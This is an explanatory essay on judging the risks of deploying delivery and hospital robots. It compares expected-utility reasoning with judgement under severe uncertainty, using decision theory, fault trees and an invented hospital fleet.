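# Judging the risks of deploying an intelligent mobile robot: when expected utility applies and when qualitative judgement is needed

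## The decision to deploy a robot that is only partly understood

An intelligent mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings, senses them and chooses its own actions without continuous human control. Examples include pavement delivery carts, hospital robots that carry blood samples, driverless taxis and many drones. A factory welding arm is not an intelligent mobile robot, because it stays in place and repeats one movement.

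An intelligent mobile robot often travels to where people are, and its makers cannot fully predict what it will do there. Someone still has to decide whether to deploy it. One way is to calculate its expected utility, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, and then compare the total with that for not using the robot. This works well when the numbers are available, but often they are missing or come from a different building or an earlier version of the software. The decision then needs reasoned judgement that does not rely on a precise probability.

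### Robots at work in late 2026

The fixed factory arm is still the most common working robot. The worldwide stock of industrial robots was 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) says that most deployed robots are single-purpose machines like the factory arm, and calls the more versatile AI-driven ones "glitchy".

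Sales of mobile robots are growing faster. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports figures from the International Federation of Robotics showing that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. The transport and logistics category covers goods-moving machines in general, so some may not fit the definition above. Many also operate away from the public. The federation's report on 2024 sales, *service robots see global growth boom*, ranked indoor transport "without public traffic" as the most important use within the category.

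Counts of the robots that work among patients and pedestrians are patchier and come mostly from the companies that sell the robots. Moxi, a hospital robot with an arm, fetches supplies, lab samples and medicines in over 25 American hospital facilities, according to Serve Robotics' *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*. Serve, which runs pavement delivery robots, bought Moxi's maker in January 2026 for $29 million, according to The Robot Report. DoNews' *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (2026) puts Serve's own pavement fleet at more than 2,000 robots, but a language model wrote this Chinese news brief, so the number is only indicative. The company Avride added pavement robots in Arlington, Virginia, over the summer but declined to disclose how many, according to ARLnow's *Delivery robots’ presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026). Outsiders need a fleet's size and operating hours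 to turn a count of accidents into a rate.

There are fewer humanoids. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, many of which need a remote human operator and so fall outside the definition. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 shipments for 2026, nearly twelve times as many, though the two figures may not cover the same machines.

### Two kinds of limited knowledge

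"Limited knowledge" can refer to the robot's incomplete information about its surroundings. Its sensors have a limited range and field of view, and it may miss a child behind a laundry trolley or mistake a glass door for open space. The phrase can also refer to what the people deciding whether to deploy the robot do not know about it, such as how it will respond once it detects the child, or how often it will misidentify the door.

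Better sensors give a robot more information about its surroundings, but they may not help the hospital predict what the robot will do. A simple cart that stops whenever its bumper touches something has almost no information about the corridor, yet the hospital can confidently predict its behaviour. A robot with cameras, laser scanners and a control program learned from data may have a detailed picture of the same corridor, while nobody can say how it will act when a bed, a cleaner and an open lift all appear at once.

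Rachman and colleagues put decision-makers at the centre of robot safety, arguing that people can use a robot only if they can predict its behaviour. They give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day, which "could be costly" in a factory and "could be deadly" in a hospital. The arithmetic is right, and it usefully shows that 99% can sound safer than it is. But it counts mistakes rather than injuries, and some mistakes, such as missing a lift button and having to try again, injure nobody. It also assumes that the 99% figure is known, but a hospital does not have that figure for a new robot in a new building.

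Learning also makes the risks harder to judge. The new version of Moxi relies on a model that learns from the whole fleet and, according to the announcement *Diligent Begins Rolling Out Moxi 2.0 Delivery Robot for Hospitals*, "improves continually with every deployment". If so, the robot learns more about hospitals over time, but a hospital may understand the robot less well, because it has changed somewhat since the hospital tested it.

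### Who decides, and what they can choose

Three parties can make the decision. The maker decides whether to sell the robot, the operator (a hospital, a warehouse, a delivery company) decides whether to put it to work, and a regulator or city council decides whether to allow it. The maker knows the software and its test record, the operator knows the building and how people use it, and a council may know little about either. Who has the final say is disputed. *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026) reports that in September 2026 San Diego's council called for local control over driverless vehicles.

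The options are to deploy, refuse, restrict or delay, and cities and companies took up all of them in the last months of 2026.

*Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (Browning, 2026) reported that Deliveroo, the British food-delivery company, had chosen to deploy pavement robots as a permanent commercial service and no longer as a trial. The robots would start in London's Canary Wharf in October, then expand to five more places, including Leeds and Nottingham. Serve's robots expanded to three more Chicago neighbourhoods, with over 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

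In *Restoring Vancouver's Leadership as an Inclusive, Compassionate and Resilient City*, a motion for a meeting on 18 November, Councillor Maloney (2026) proposed ending the city's work on a pilot of food-delivery robots. Maloney's reasons were that the robots privatise public space, create barriers to accessibility and affect local jobs. These objections would still apply if the robots never had an accident.

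Minneapolis's city council tried to restrict driverless vehicles by passing an ordinance that would have required a human monitor in them, but the mayor vetoed it and an attempt to override the veto failed on a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Portland's council considered delaying delivery drones with a moratorium, according to OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026). The range of choices is the same for a pavement cart, but cars and drones can do more damage, so a restriction that suits them may be excessive for the cart.

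If a hospital refuses the robot, nurses and porters will go on pushing heavy carts, and any strained backs and late medicines that result will continue. If it delays the decision, it will learn more only if somebody uses the time to test the robot. A restricted deployment, say at night or on one floor, can produce evidence that a moratorium alone cannot.

### An invented hospital fleet

Real deployments rarely provide all the facts needed for a decision, so an invented example is useful. Suppose a company offers a 120 kg wheeled delivery robot, and its customers are considering identical machines for a warehouse aisle closed to people, a hospital corridor and a city pavement.

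The hospital would run 50 of these robots for 4,000 hours a year each, or about 11 hours a day. That comes to 200,000 robot-hours a year:

50 robots × 4,000 hours = 200,000 robot-hours

The fleet's total operating hours matter because a failure that is rare for one robot can happen regularly across the fleet. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 hours on average, a single robot would go about 50 years between failures, and a hospital testing one robot for a month would almost certainly not see one. The whole fleet would have about one a year.

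### Risk, uncertainty and severe uncertainty

In everyday speech a risk is any possible harm. Decision theory uses the word more narrowly. A decision under risk is a choice in which the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as they are at a roulette table. The standard rule for such choices is to take the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. If option *a* can lead to outcomes 1 to *n*, its expected utility is

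EU(*a*) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* under that option and uᵢ is its utility. Utility need not track money. A hospital that could not survive one enormous lawsuit can give that loss more weight than its price in dollars.

Consider one delivery in the warehouse aisle, with utilities made up for the purpose. Either the robot arrives, which is worth +1, or it jams and blocks the aisle, which is worth −50. Let the present arrangement, with a person driving a forklift, count as 0. If the robot jams on one trip in a thousand, then

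EU(deploy) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−50) = 0.949

This is above 0, so the warehouse should use the robot. At a jam probability of 3%, the sum becomes 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53, and the warehouse should keep its forklift. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability of a jam is 1 in 51, just under 2%.

Now suppose the maker has rewritten the navigation software, and the engineers can say only that the chance of a jam is between 0.1% and 3%. The outcomes and their values are the same, but expected utility now ranges from +0.949 to −0.53, so the formula alone no longer determines which option to choose. This is a decision under uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

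The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, which he considered so different from the unmeasurable kind that it was hardly uncertainty at all. Firms can plan around a measurable chance of loss, and he thought unmeasurable uncertainty helped explain why profits exist. The same distinction applies to a hospital deciding whether it can budget for its robots' accidents or needs another way to think about them.

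Some theorists deny that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty goes very deep. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s showed that a person whose preferences among bets obey certain rules of consistency behaves as if they had a probability for every event, including events with no track record. On this view, the warehouse manager can always find her probability by looking at which bets she would accept. This serious objection shows that missing statistics never make calculation impossible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone else should give weight to the result. A manager's readiness to bet and a record of 200,000 robot-hours can both yield "one in a thousand", but only the record gives a patient in the corridor much reason to accept that figure. Knight's distinction is therefore still useful for decisions that expose other people to harm, because the source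 of the probability matters in those decisions.

Knight was not explicit about whether the person deciding at least knows what could happen. Severe uncertainty is incomplete knowledge that is hard to express in probabilities, and often the list of possible outcomes is incomplete too. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on severe uncertainty, define it more broadly. On their definition, people may be uncertain about the right model of how the parts of a system affect one another, the probabilities to put into the model, the correct theory of rational choice, or the ethical questions that the situation raises. They quote John Maynard Keynes, who wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, which he contrasted with roulette.

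A robot fleet is easier to study than a war because fifty similar machines make the same trips every day, so use will reduce some of the ignorance. Still, Andreoletti and colleagues count autonomous robots among the cases of severe uncertainty, citing the philosopher Viola Schiaffonati's work on how hard it is to predict their behaviour in complex environments. A calculation cannot include an outcome that nobody thought of, and Andreoletti and colleagues warn that people tend to ignore severe uncertainty, particularly when developing technology, because exact methods handle it badly.

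The three settings of the invented robot differ mainly in how fully the operator can list the possible outcomes and estimate their probabilities. In the closed warehouse aisle the outcomes are few (a jam, a dropped load, a dented rack) and the operator can soon count how often each occurs, so the choice comes close to a decision under risk. On the pavement the robot meets dogs, roadworks, ice, cyclists and teenagers who try to sit on it, and any list of outcomes will have gaps. The hospital corridor lies between the two. Staff can name most of what might go wrong, such as a collision with a patient on crutches or a late delivery of medicine, but they have no accident rate for their own building. They may also miss something important, such as the robot losing power across a fire door during an evacuation.

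## What must hold for expected utility to settle the decision

An operator can multiply and add as soon as it has some numbers, however poor they are. The total should settle the choice only if five conditions hold:

1. Somebody has listed the outcomes that matter.
2. Evidence supports the probability of each outcome.
3. The harms and benefits fit on one scale of value.
4. It is acceptable to add up gains and losses that fall on different people.
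5. The robot and its setting are still as they were when somebody assessed them.

No single author gives this full list, but each condition has its defenders. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson supplies much of the case for the first, second and fifth. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), he argues that nobody has a method for finding every chain of events that could lead to a major accident in a complex system. He wants analysts to distinguish probabilities estimated by experts from those based on observed frequencies. He also warns against applying accident statistics from an earlier model of a machine to a significantly redesigned one.

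On the third condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives reason to doubt that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching age sixty. On the fourth, Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) objects that ordinary risk analysis lets a large enough gain for one person justify any harm to another.

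The fifth condition could count as part of the second, since an accident rate measured on old software is weak evidence about new software. It is listed separately because it can fail after everyone has agreed on the decision, when the maker updates the software.

A condition can also fail slightly without doing any damage, as long as the remaining error could not reverse the choice. Suppose the warehouse manager thinks the robot jams on 0.1% of trips and the true figure is 1%. Her estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but the robot's expected utility at the true rate is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and it still beats the forklift.

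### Why maximise expected utility at all

Good inputs do not explain why a person should multiply and add them, when she could simply avoid the option with the worst possible outcome. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They started from a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and laid down four axioms:

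- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

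They proved that her preferences obey all four axioms if and only if she ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. In the warehouse example a jam was worth −50, with the forklift at 0 and a safe arrival at +1. The manager could reach that number by asking herself how often the robot would have to jam before she no longer cared which of the two she used. If her answer is one trip in 51, a jam must be worth −50, because

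(50/51) × 1 + (1/51) × (−50) = 0

She could double every number and add 10, making the forklift 10, an arrival 12 and a jam −90, without changing any of her choices.

People dispute some of the axioms. Continuity rules out treating any harm as infinitely bad, so a hospital that would accept no chance of killing a patient in return for quicker deliveries violates continuity. Many people see death as infinitely bad, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which means accepting a small risk of death for a small gain.

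The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous counterexample to independence, a pair of common choices that no utility function fits. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But if a 66% chance of $2,400 is taken away from both options, many of them prefer the remaining 33% chance of $2,500 to the remaining 34% chance of $2,400.

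Even if one accepts all the axioms, the theorem covers only options whose probabilities are already given. The encyclopedia contrasts this with the case of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. A hospital with accident records from another hospital must make a similar judgement about whether those records apply to its own circumstances.

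The theorem also applies to only one person at a time. Two people can rank every lottery identically even if one would be delighted with the best outcome and the other would consider it only the least bad. Adding their utilities therefore requires a further assumption about how to compare them, so the fourth condition does not follow from the theorem.

### Savage's theorem and small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derives probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. The preferences are among acts, each of which fixes an outcome for every possible state of the world. Suppose the warehouse manager would rather win $100 if the robot completes its next 50 trips without a jam than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads. She evidently thinks a jam-free run is more likely than not, and comparing the robot bet with lotteries at other odds would narrow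 down her probability further.

Savage proved that if a decision-maker's preferences obey his axioms, she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. The most debated axiom is the sure-thing principle: when choosing between two acts, she should ignore any states in which both lead to the same outcome.

This result requires the manager to have preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including absurd ones, such as an act that makes the robot skid on a wet floor in the state where the floor is dry. The sure-thing principle is also reasonable only if the states do not depend on what she chooses, and on a pavement they often do. Teenagers behave differently when there are robots they can sit on, so an operator cannot treat "the pavement stays clear" as a fact that holds or fails regardless of deployment. The philosopher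 Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids this problem by making each probability conditional on the act, but in his theory a person's preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities.

Savage confined his theory to what he called small worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. Savage's son recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that his father contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". The theory formalises the first, and Savage wrote that it was "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" that way, or to play chess.

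Chess is a useful example because a player cannot work through all the positions, even though the rules are complete and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A robot operator cannot work through every possible situation either, and also lacks a complete set of rules.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) stresses that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. On Binmore's reading, a person does most of the work before the axioms apply. She imagines each course events might take, asks what she would believe after it, and adjusts those beliefs until they are consistent. Only then does she have a prior, the set of probabilities she starts from before new evidence arrives. If something happens that she never imagined, she has to rethink. A hospital that has not considered that a robot might lose power in a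 fire doorway has no belief about that event to adjust.

Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022) make the same division for automated planning in *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*, using a five-level scale of uncertainty. They assign the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to cases where the probabilities are known or statistics can reveal them, and Savage's theorem to cases where statistics can reveal them only in part. They assign neither theorem to the last level, where no amount of data would help.

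### The casino and the jungle

Engineers seldom assess risks by asking people about bets. Hansson says that all the main kinds of technological risk analysis rest on a model he calls "objectivist expected utility". In this model, a probability is a frequency or a physical tendency, not merely someone's degree of belief, and value is a measurable quantity, such as the number of deaths. If 200 divers each face a 0.1% chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. Outsiders can check both inputs, which is an advantage over relying on a manager's private estimate of the odds.

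The usual argument for expected utility appeals to long-run results. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance largely evens out, so about 100 more people a year will die if seat belts are optional. Hansson accepts this reasoning for common events but not for rare ones. He compares a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people, or 0.05 expected deaths, with a 0.1 chance of killing one, or 0.1 expected deaths. The first option has fewer expected deaths, but nobody can know that choosing it will lead to fewer actual deaths, and the case taken in isolation gives no compelling reason to follow the expectation. There is such a reason if the choice belongs to a large group of similar decisions that all follow the same rule.

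Late deliveries are frequent enough to average out over the hospital fleet's 200,000 robot-hours a year, but a failure that occurs on average once in 200,000 hours is too rare to do so. If such failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the fleet has about a 37% chance of none in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. A regulator overseeing hundreds of hospitals can rely on the long-run average for that failure more safely than one hospital can.

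All this assumes that the frequencies are available. Hansson's main complaint is that analysts act as though they are available when they are not. He compares a roulette table with a jungle that nobody has entered. The explorer knows that the jungle contains tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and it probably also contains dangerous species she has never heard of. Hansson first called the habit of treating the jungle as a casino the "tuxedo syndrome", and Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, renamed it the "tuxedo fallacy". The danger is that analysts and the people they advise will have an illusion of control, believing they know how large the risks are when they do not.

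One of his examples shows how the illusion can arise in careful work. An accident will happen if two safety valves both fail, and experience shows that each fails in a given year with probability 1 in 500. Multiplying these probabilities to get 1 in 250,000 (the article mistakenly prints 25,000) is right only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew or one bout of extreme heat could disable both valves. Similarly, the invented delivery robot might have a bumper switch and a laser scanner that draw on the same battery. Well-measured failure rates for each would then be little help in estimating how often the robot loses both.

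Hansson thinks engineers should keep using these calculations. He considers tracing chains of failure a good way to find weak points, and probabilistic analysis useful alongside older practices such as safety factors and multiple barriers, which do not need a probability for every danger.

The comparison with a jungle exaggerates the ignorance in some deployments, since a fleet's operator, unlike the explorer, can count the hazards its robots meet. But the fallacy is most tempting before those counts exist, which is when the hospital has to make its first decision.

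### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reject the contrast between casino and jungle. They argue that the hospital can't avoid choosing, because refusing the robot or delaying is also a choice, and that any choice commits the person who makes it to some view of the odds. With the warehouse utilities, a manager who turns the robot down acts as if a jam were more likely than 1 in 51, even if she says she has no idea how likely it is.

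If her preferences are inconsistent, she can be exploited. Suppose she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. A trader can swap her A for B, then B for C, and then charge her a little to get A back. She now has A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Similar arguments apply to people whose betting odds do not fit together. If her preferences are consistent, Savage's theorem gives her probabilities. On this view, people in the jungle have probabilities too, though they may not have worked them out, and they can assign some probability to "something else" to cover dangers they have not thought of, so expected utility always applies. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls theorems of this kind the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility.

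The objection is strong, and it applies mainly to the first two conditions. The best-known challenge to it is in the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Ellsberg imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Before someone draws one ball at random, a person chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

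| Bet | Red (30) | Black (0–60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people very often chose I over II and IV over III, each time taking the bet whose chance of winning they knew. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, and R, B and Y are the probabilities of the three colours, choosing I over II requires R > B. Choosing IV over III requires B + Y > R + Y, and so B > R. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so what they pay on yellow should not affect the choice between them.

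Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues, including leading decision theorists. Some never broke the axioms, some broke them and felt guilty, and others broke them but kept their choices after thinking them over. Ellsberg reports that this last group once included Savage. He explained these choices by saying that people care about how much information lies behind the likelihoods and how reliable it is, as well as how good the outcomes are and how likely they seem. He called a lack of such information ambiguity. A hospital chooses as Ellsberg's majority did if it keeps its porters, whose injury rate it knows, instead of using a robot with the same estimated rate but hardly any record.

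The urn example is weaker evidence about how people behave than its fame suggests. Many later experiments confirmed the pattern, but Binmore cites three that found little aversion to ambiguity. He thinks the framing matters, especially whether subjects suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw.

Bayesians have a sharper reply about what people *should* do, from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. He uses a fair coin to combine the bets into two packages. In the first, heads gives you bet I and tails gives you bet IV. In the second, heads gives you II and tails gives you III. Whatever colour comes up, each package wins with probability exactly 1/2. Yet someone who prefers I to II and IV to III seems bound to prefer the first package. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem. His answer has some force, because Raiffa's argument needs pairs of bets in which one wins exactly when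 the other loses, and a hospital has no option that succeeds exactly when the robot turns out to be dangerous.

### Coherent and still unfounded

Even if the Bayesians are right about the urn, two warehouse managers could obey every axiom and still make different decisions. One believes the jam rate is 0.1% and deploys the robot, while the other believes it is 3% and keeps the forklift. They can't use Savage's theorem to determine who is right. Binmore makes the same point with a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. If she bets consistently, her probabilities satisfy the axioms even though they are wrong about the wheel.

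In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that without information the choice of a prior is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. They see rationality as a compromise between coherence and justification. In *Rationality of belief* (2012), they add that people often lack the information to form a prior at all.

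A Bayesian can answer that the manager must still choose even if she admits ignorance, and that any other method she uses may be just as arbitrary. The Bayesian can also point out that if the two managers watch the same stream of trips, their probabilities will converge. This is a good answer for the warehouse, but it requires a list of possibilities that includes the truth and a jam rate that stays stable long enough to learn. If the maker rewrites the software every month, the managers may be converging on the jam rate of an earlier version.

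The other main reply concerns the people the decision affects. A subjective probability is one person's, and Binmore sees no particular reason why anyone else's should resemble it. Hansson adds that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk, and that it is not irrational for them to count it. A patient, or someone acting for her, can check a test record but not a manager's confidence, so a decision that exposes her to harm should rest on records where possible.

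Bayesians can fairly reply here too that a manager can publish her probabilities, her grounds for them, and the totals that other probabilities would give. These are easier to check than a committee's report that the risk is "acceptable", and omitting the number does not make that judgement better founded. But the published totals may show that different probabilities lead to different decisions, as they do with the two warehouse managers' jam rates. If the evidence cannot rule out either rate, the manager needs a further rule for choosing.

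Hansson also objects that nobody could carry out the Bayesian programme. People cannot keep a probability for every statement about the world, so they treat many of their beliefs as settled. An engineer, for example, questions one part of a design while taking the rest for granted. Hansson imagines finding a revolver empty and saying that he knows it is unloaded, then refusing to let anyone fire it at his head. A Bayesian would say that he gave a bullet some tiny probability all along, and that the stakes made it matter. That may be true, but no robot designer keeps such a probability for every weld and wire. She needs to know which settled beliefs to question again when the robot moves from an empty aisle to a corridor full of patients.

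The second condition stands because the Bayesian objection shows only that an operator can always calculate an expected utility, not that the operator's probabilities are supported well enough to justify imposing the result on other people.

### First verdicts on the three settings

The same 120 kg robot meets the conditions to different degrees in the three places where its customers might use it.

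| Condition | Warehouse aisle | Hospital corridor | City pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes listed | Nearly all | Most, perhaps with serious gaps | No |
| Probabilities supported | Soon, by counting trips | Not yet for this building | At best for common events |
| Values on one scale | Yes, in money | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Sums across people acceptable | Largely | Disputed | Disputed most |
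| Robot and setting stable | Until the next update | Only if the hospital controls updates | No |

In the warehouse, expected utility can settle the decision. The firm pays for the jams and gains from the deliveries, and it can price both. It also needs a jam rate for the current software and the maker's agreement not to change that software without notice. Until it has counted enough trips to estimate the jam rate, it is still choosing under uncertainty.

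The hospital can use expected utility for part of its decision. It can count late deliveries and put a price on them, and it may find that the robots save a good deal of staff time. Collisions are harder to assess, because the hospital has no rate for its own corridors and has to weigh a patient's broken hip against porters' strained backs, which are harms to different people. The fifth condition is also in doubt from the first day if the robot learns from the whole fleet, as the new Moxi does. The hospital should therefore take the expected utility into account without letting it settle the decision.

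Expected utility does not settle whether to deploy a delivery robot on the pavement. The operator can estimate how often the robot will get stuck at a kerb, but the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and the weather, roadworks and behaviour of passers-by keep changing. Many people who have not ordered anything also have to step around the robot.

More robot-hours would help meet the second condition and, by revealing surprises, the first. They would do little to meet the third and fourth, which depend on how people value the outcomes and who bears them.

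## Deployment as a technical and economic question

A fixed factory arm behind a fence is the easiest robot to assess by calculation. In *Service robotics*, Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011) describe the production hall as a confined space arranged around the production process and the rules for safe work. The arm follows a planned path. Long, Long and colleagues (2018) explain that this method assumes the surroundings stay the same and have been measured precisely, so factories keep such robots in isolated, tightly controlled places.

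These arrangements largely meet the five conditions. The fence keeps the list of injuries short, because almost the only way to get hurt is to be inside it while the arm is running. Fault probabilities can be estimated because the arm repeats the same movement many times. An arm that makes a weld every 30 seconds makes about a million in a year of continuous running, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 welds will occur about ten times. The staff are trained, and the program stays the same until an engineer changes it.

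Caging a robot costs money. Decker, Fischer and Ott (2017), in *Service Robotics and Human Labor*, point out that the cage takes up space, needs protective devices and generally prevents the firm from changing the workflow while the system is running. In return, the firm can calculate the robot's risks.

### When the robot leaves the production hall

Decker works in technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences to help people decide what to do about it. In the 2011 article, Decker and colleagues ask separate technical, economic, legal, psychological and ethical questions about service robots.

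The technical question can be treated as a checklist. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot succeeds if it cleans the floor in a reasonable time without damaging the furniture or making too much noise. The economic questions include what it costs to adapt the building and whether the people who pay also collect the revenue. Lawyers ask who is liable for an injury, especially if the robot adapts its own behaviour in ways nobody can predict in detail. The ethical questions are whether a robot should do the work at all and what would count as doing it well.

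Keeping these questions separate is useful because a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another. For example, a fleet of robots might make money while leaving an injured visitor with nobody to sue. But the questions overlap. Decker and colleagues ask whether a successful care service includes friendliness. If it does, engineers cannot finish the technical checklist until somebody has decided what good care is. This matters more for a robot that washes patients than for a cart that carries linen.

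Outside the production hall, the people around the robot are also different. Decker and colleagues report that of the 77,000 commercial service robots sold worldwide by the end of 2010, 30% worked in defence, rescue and security and 25% in agriculture, where experts could supervise them or owners could protect the surroundings. A farmer can adapt a cowshed to a milking robot and train the staff. The operator of a railway station or hospital can adapt the building only so far, and can train staff but not visitors or passers-by who have nothing to do with the robot.

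### From a broken part to an injury

The technical half of the calculation starts with a list of harmful events and works backwards to the failures that could cause them. A common tool for this is the fault tree, which engineers introduced in 1961 to analyse a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). American aviation and nuclear regulators require fault trees, as does the vehicle standard ISO 26262, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti et al., 2023).

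At the top of the tree is the event to be avoided, and at the bottom are the basic failures. Gates connect them. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If failures A and B are independent,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

When both probabilities are small, the OR formula gives almost exactly their sum.

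Consider the invented delivery robot, again with made-up figures. The top event is that the robot fails to stop for a person in its path. This happens if the brake fails OR if the laser scanner AND the bumper switch are both dead. On any occasion when the robot has to stop, suppose the scanner is dead with probability 1 in 1,000, the switch with probability 1 in 500, and the brake fails with probability 8 in a million. Then

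P(both sensors dead) = 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002

P(robot fails to stop) ≈ 0.000002 + 0.000008 = 0.00001

The robot fails to stop once in every 100,000 times it needs to. If it has to stop for somebody once an hour, and one failure in ten causes a serious injury, the rate is one serious injury per million robot-hours.

Suppose that the scanner and the switch share a small battery, which is flat on 90 occasions in a million without setting off an alarm. This third way to fail raises the probability of not stopping to about 0.0001. The accident rate is now ten times higher, at one serious injury per 100,000 hours, although every figure in the original tree was correct. This illustrates Hansson's warning about the two safety valves. It also shows why fault trees are useful, because an engineer who adds the battery to the tree can remove most of the danger by making the robot stop whenever a sensor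 loses power.

Jahanian works through a fault tree for an industrial safety system with three sensors and two valves. The probability that the system is out of action is about 4.5 in 100,000. Roughly 95% of that comes from both valves having failed, so better sensors would hardly help. Each valve fails 1.5 times per million hours, but nobody notices until the yearly test, so it is out of action about 0.66% of the time. Testing twice a year would roughly halve that figure and cut the chance of both valves being out of action to about a quarter.

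Some robot parts have similar figures. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) includes an example in which an ultrasonic obstacle sensor has a rate of 50,000 missed-obstacle failures per billion hours. With one such sensor on each robot, the hospital fleet would have about ten of these failures a year. But this rate covers only random sensor faults, and a robot that relies on learned vision can miss a child even when every part is working.

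Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tried to estimate the rate of that kind of error. Their system uses camera images to predict regions where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds, and it stops a robot arm if the arm could reach them. They used recordings kept back from training to adjust the size of these regions, aiming for each to contain the true position 99.99% of the time. They then placed the test predictions that still failed at random around a simulated arm 265 billion times, and four of those placements led to a dangerous failure.

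They calculated from this, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures would occur at most 0.95 times per million hours. The usual target for collaborative robots is between 0.1 and 1. Without the adjustment, the limit would have been about 16,000 per million hours, or one every 62 hours.

This is progress towards a failure rate for learned vision, but the rate depends heavily on the test conditions. The simulated person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, and all the test recordings come from one human subject. Thumm and colleagues also assume that only one person is present, which is rarely true in a hospital corridor. They say the rate alone would not be enough for certification.

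### Putting a price on an injury

The calculation also needs a figure for the loss an accident would cause. Long and colleagues consider this loss more subjective than the accident's probability. Some robot planners avoid the need for this figure by treating all failures as equally bad, even though a head-on collision is far worse than a scrape.

Government economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $50 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is the $5 million they would together pay to prevent one expected death.

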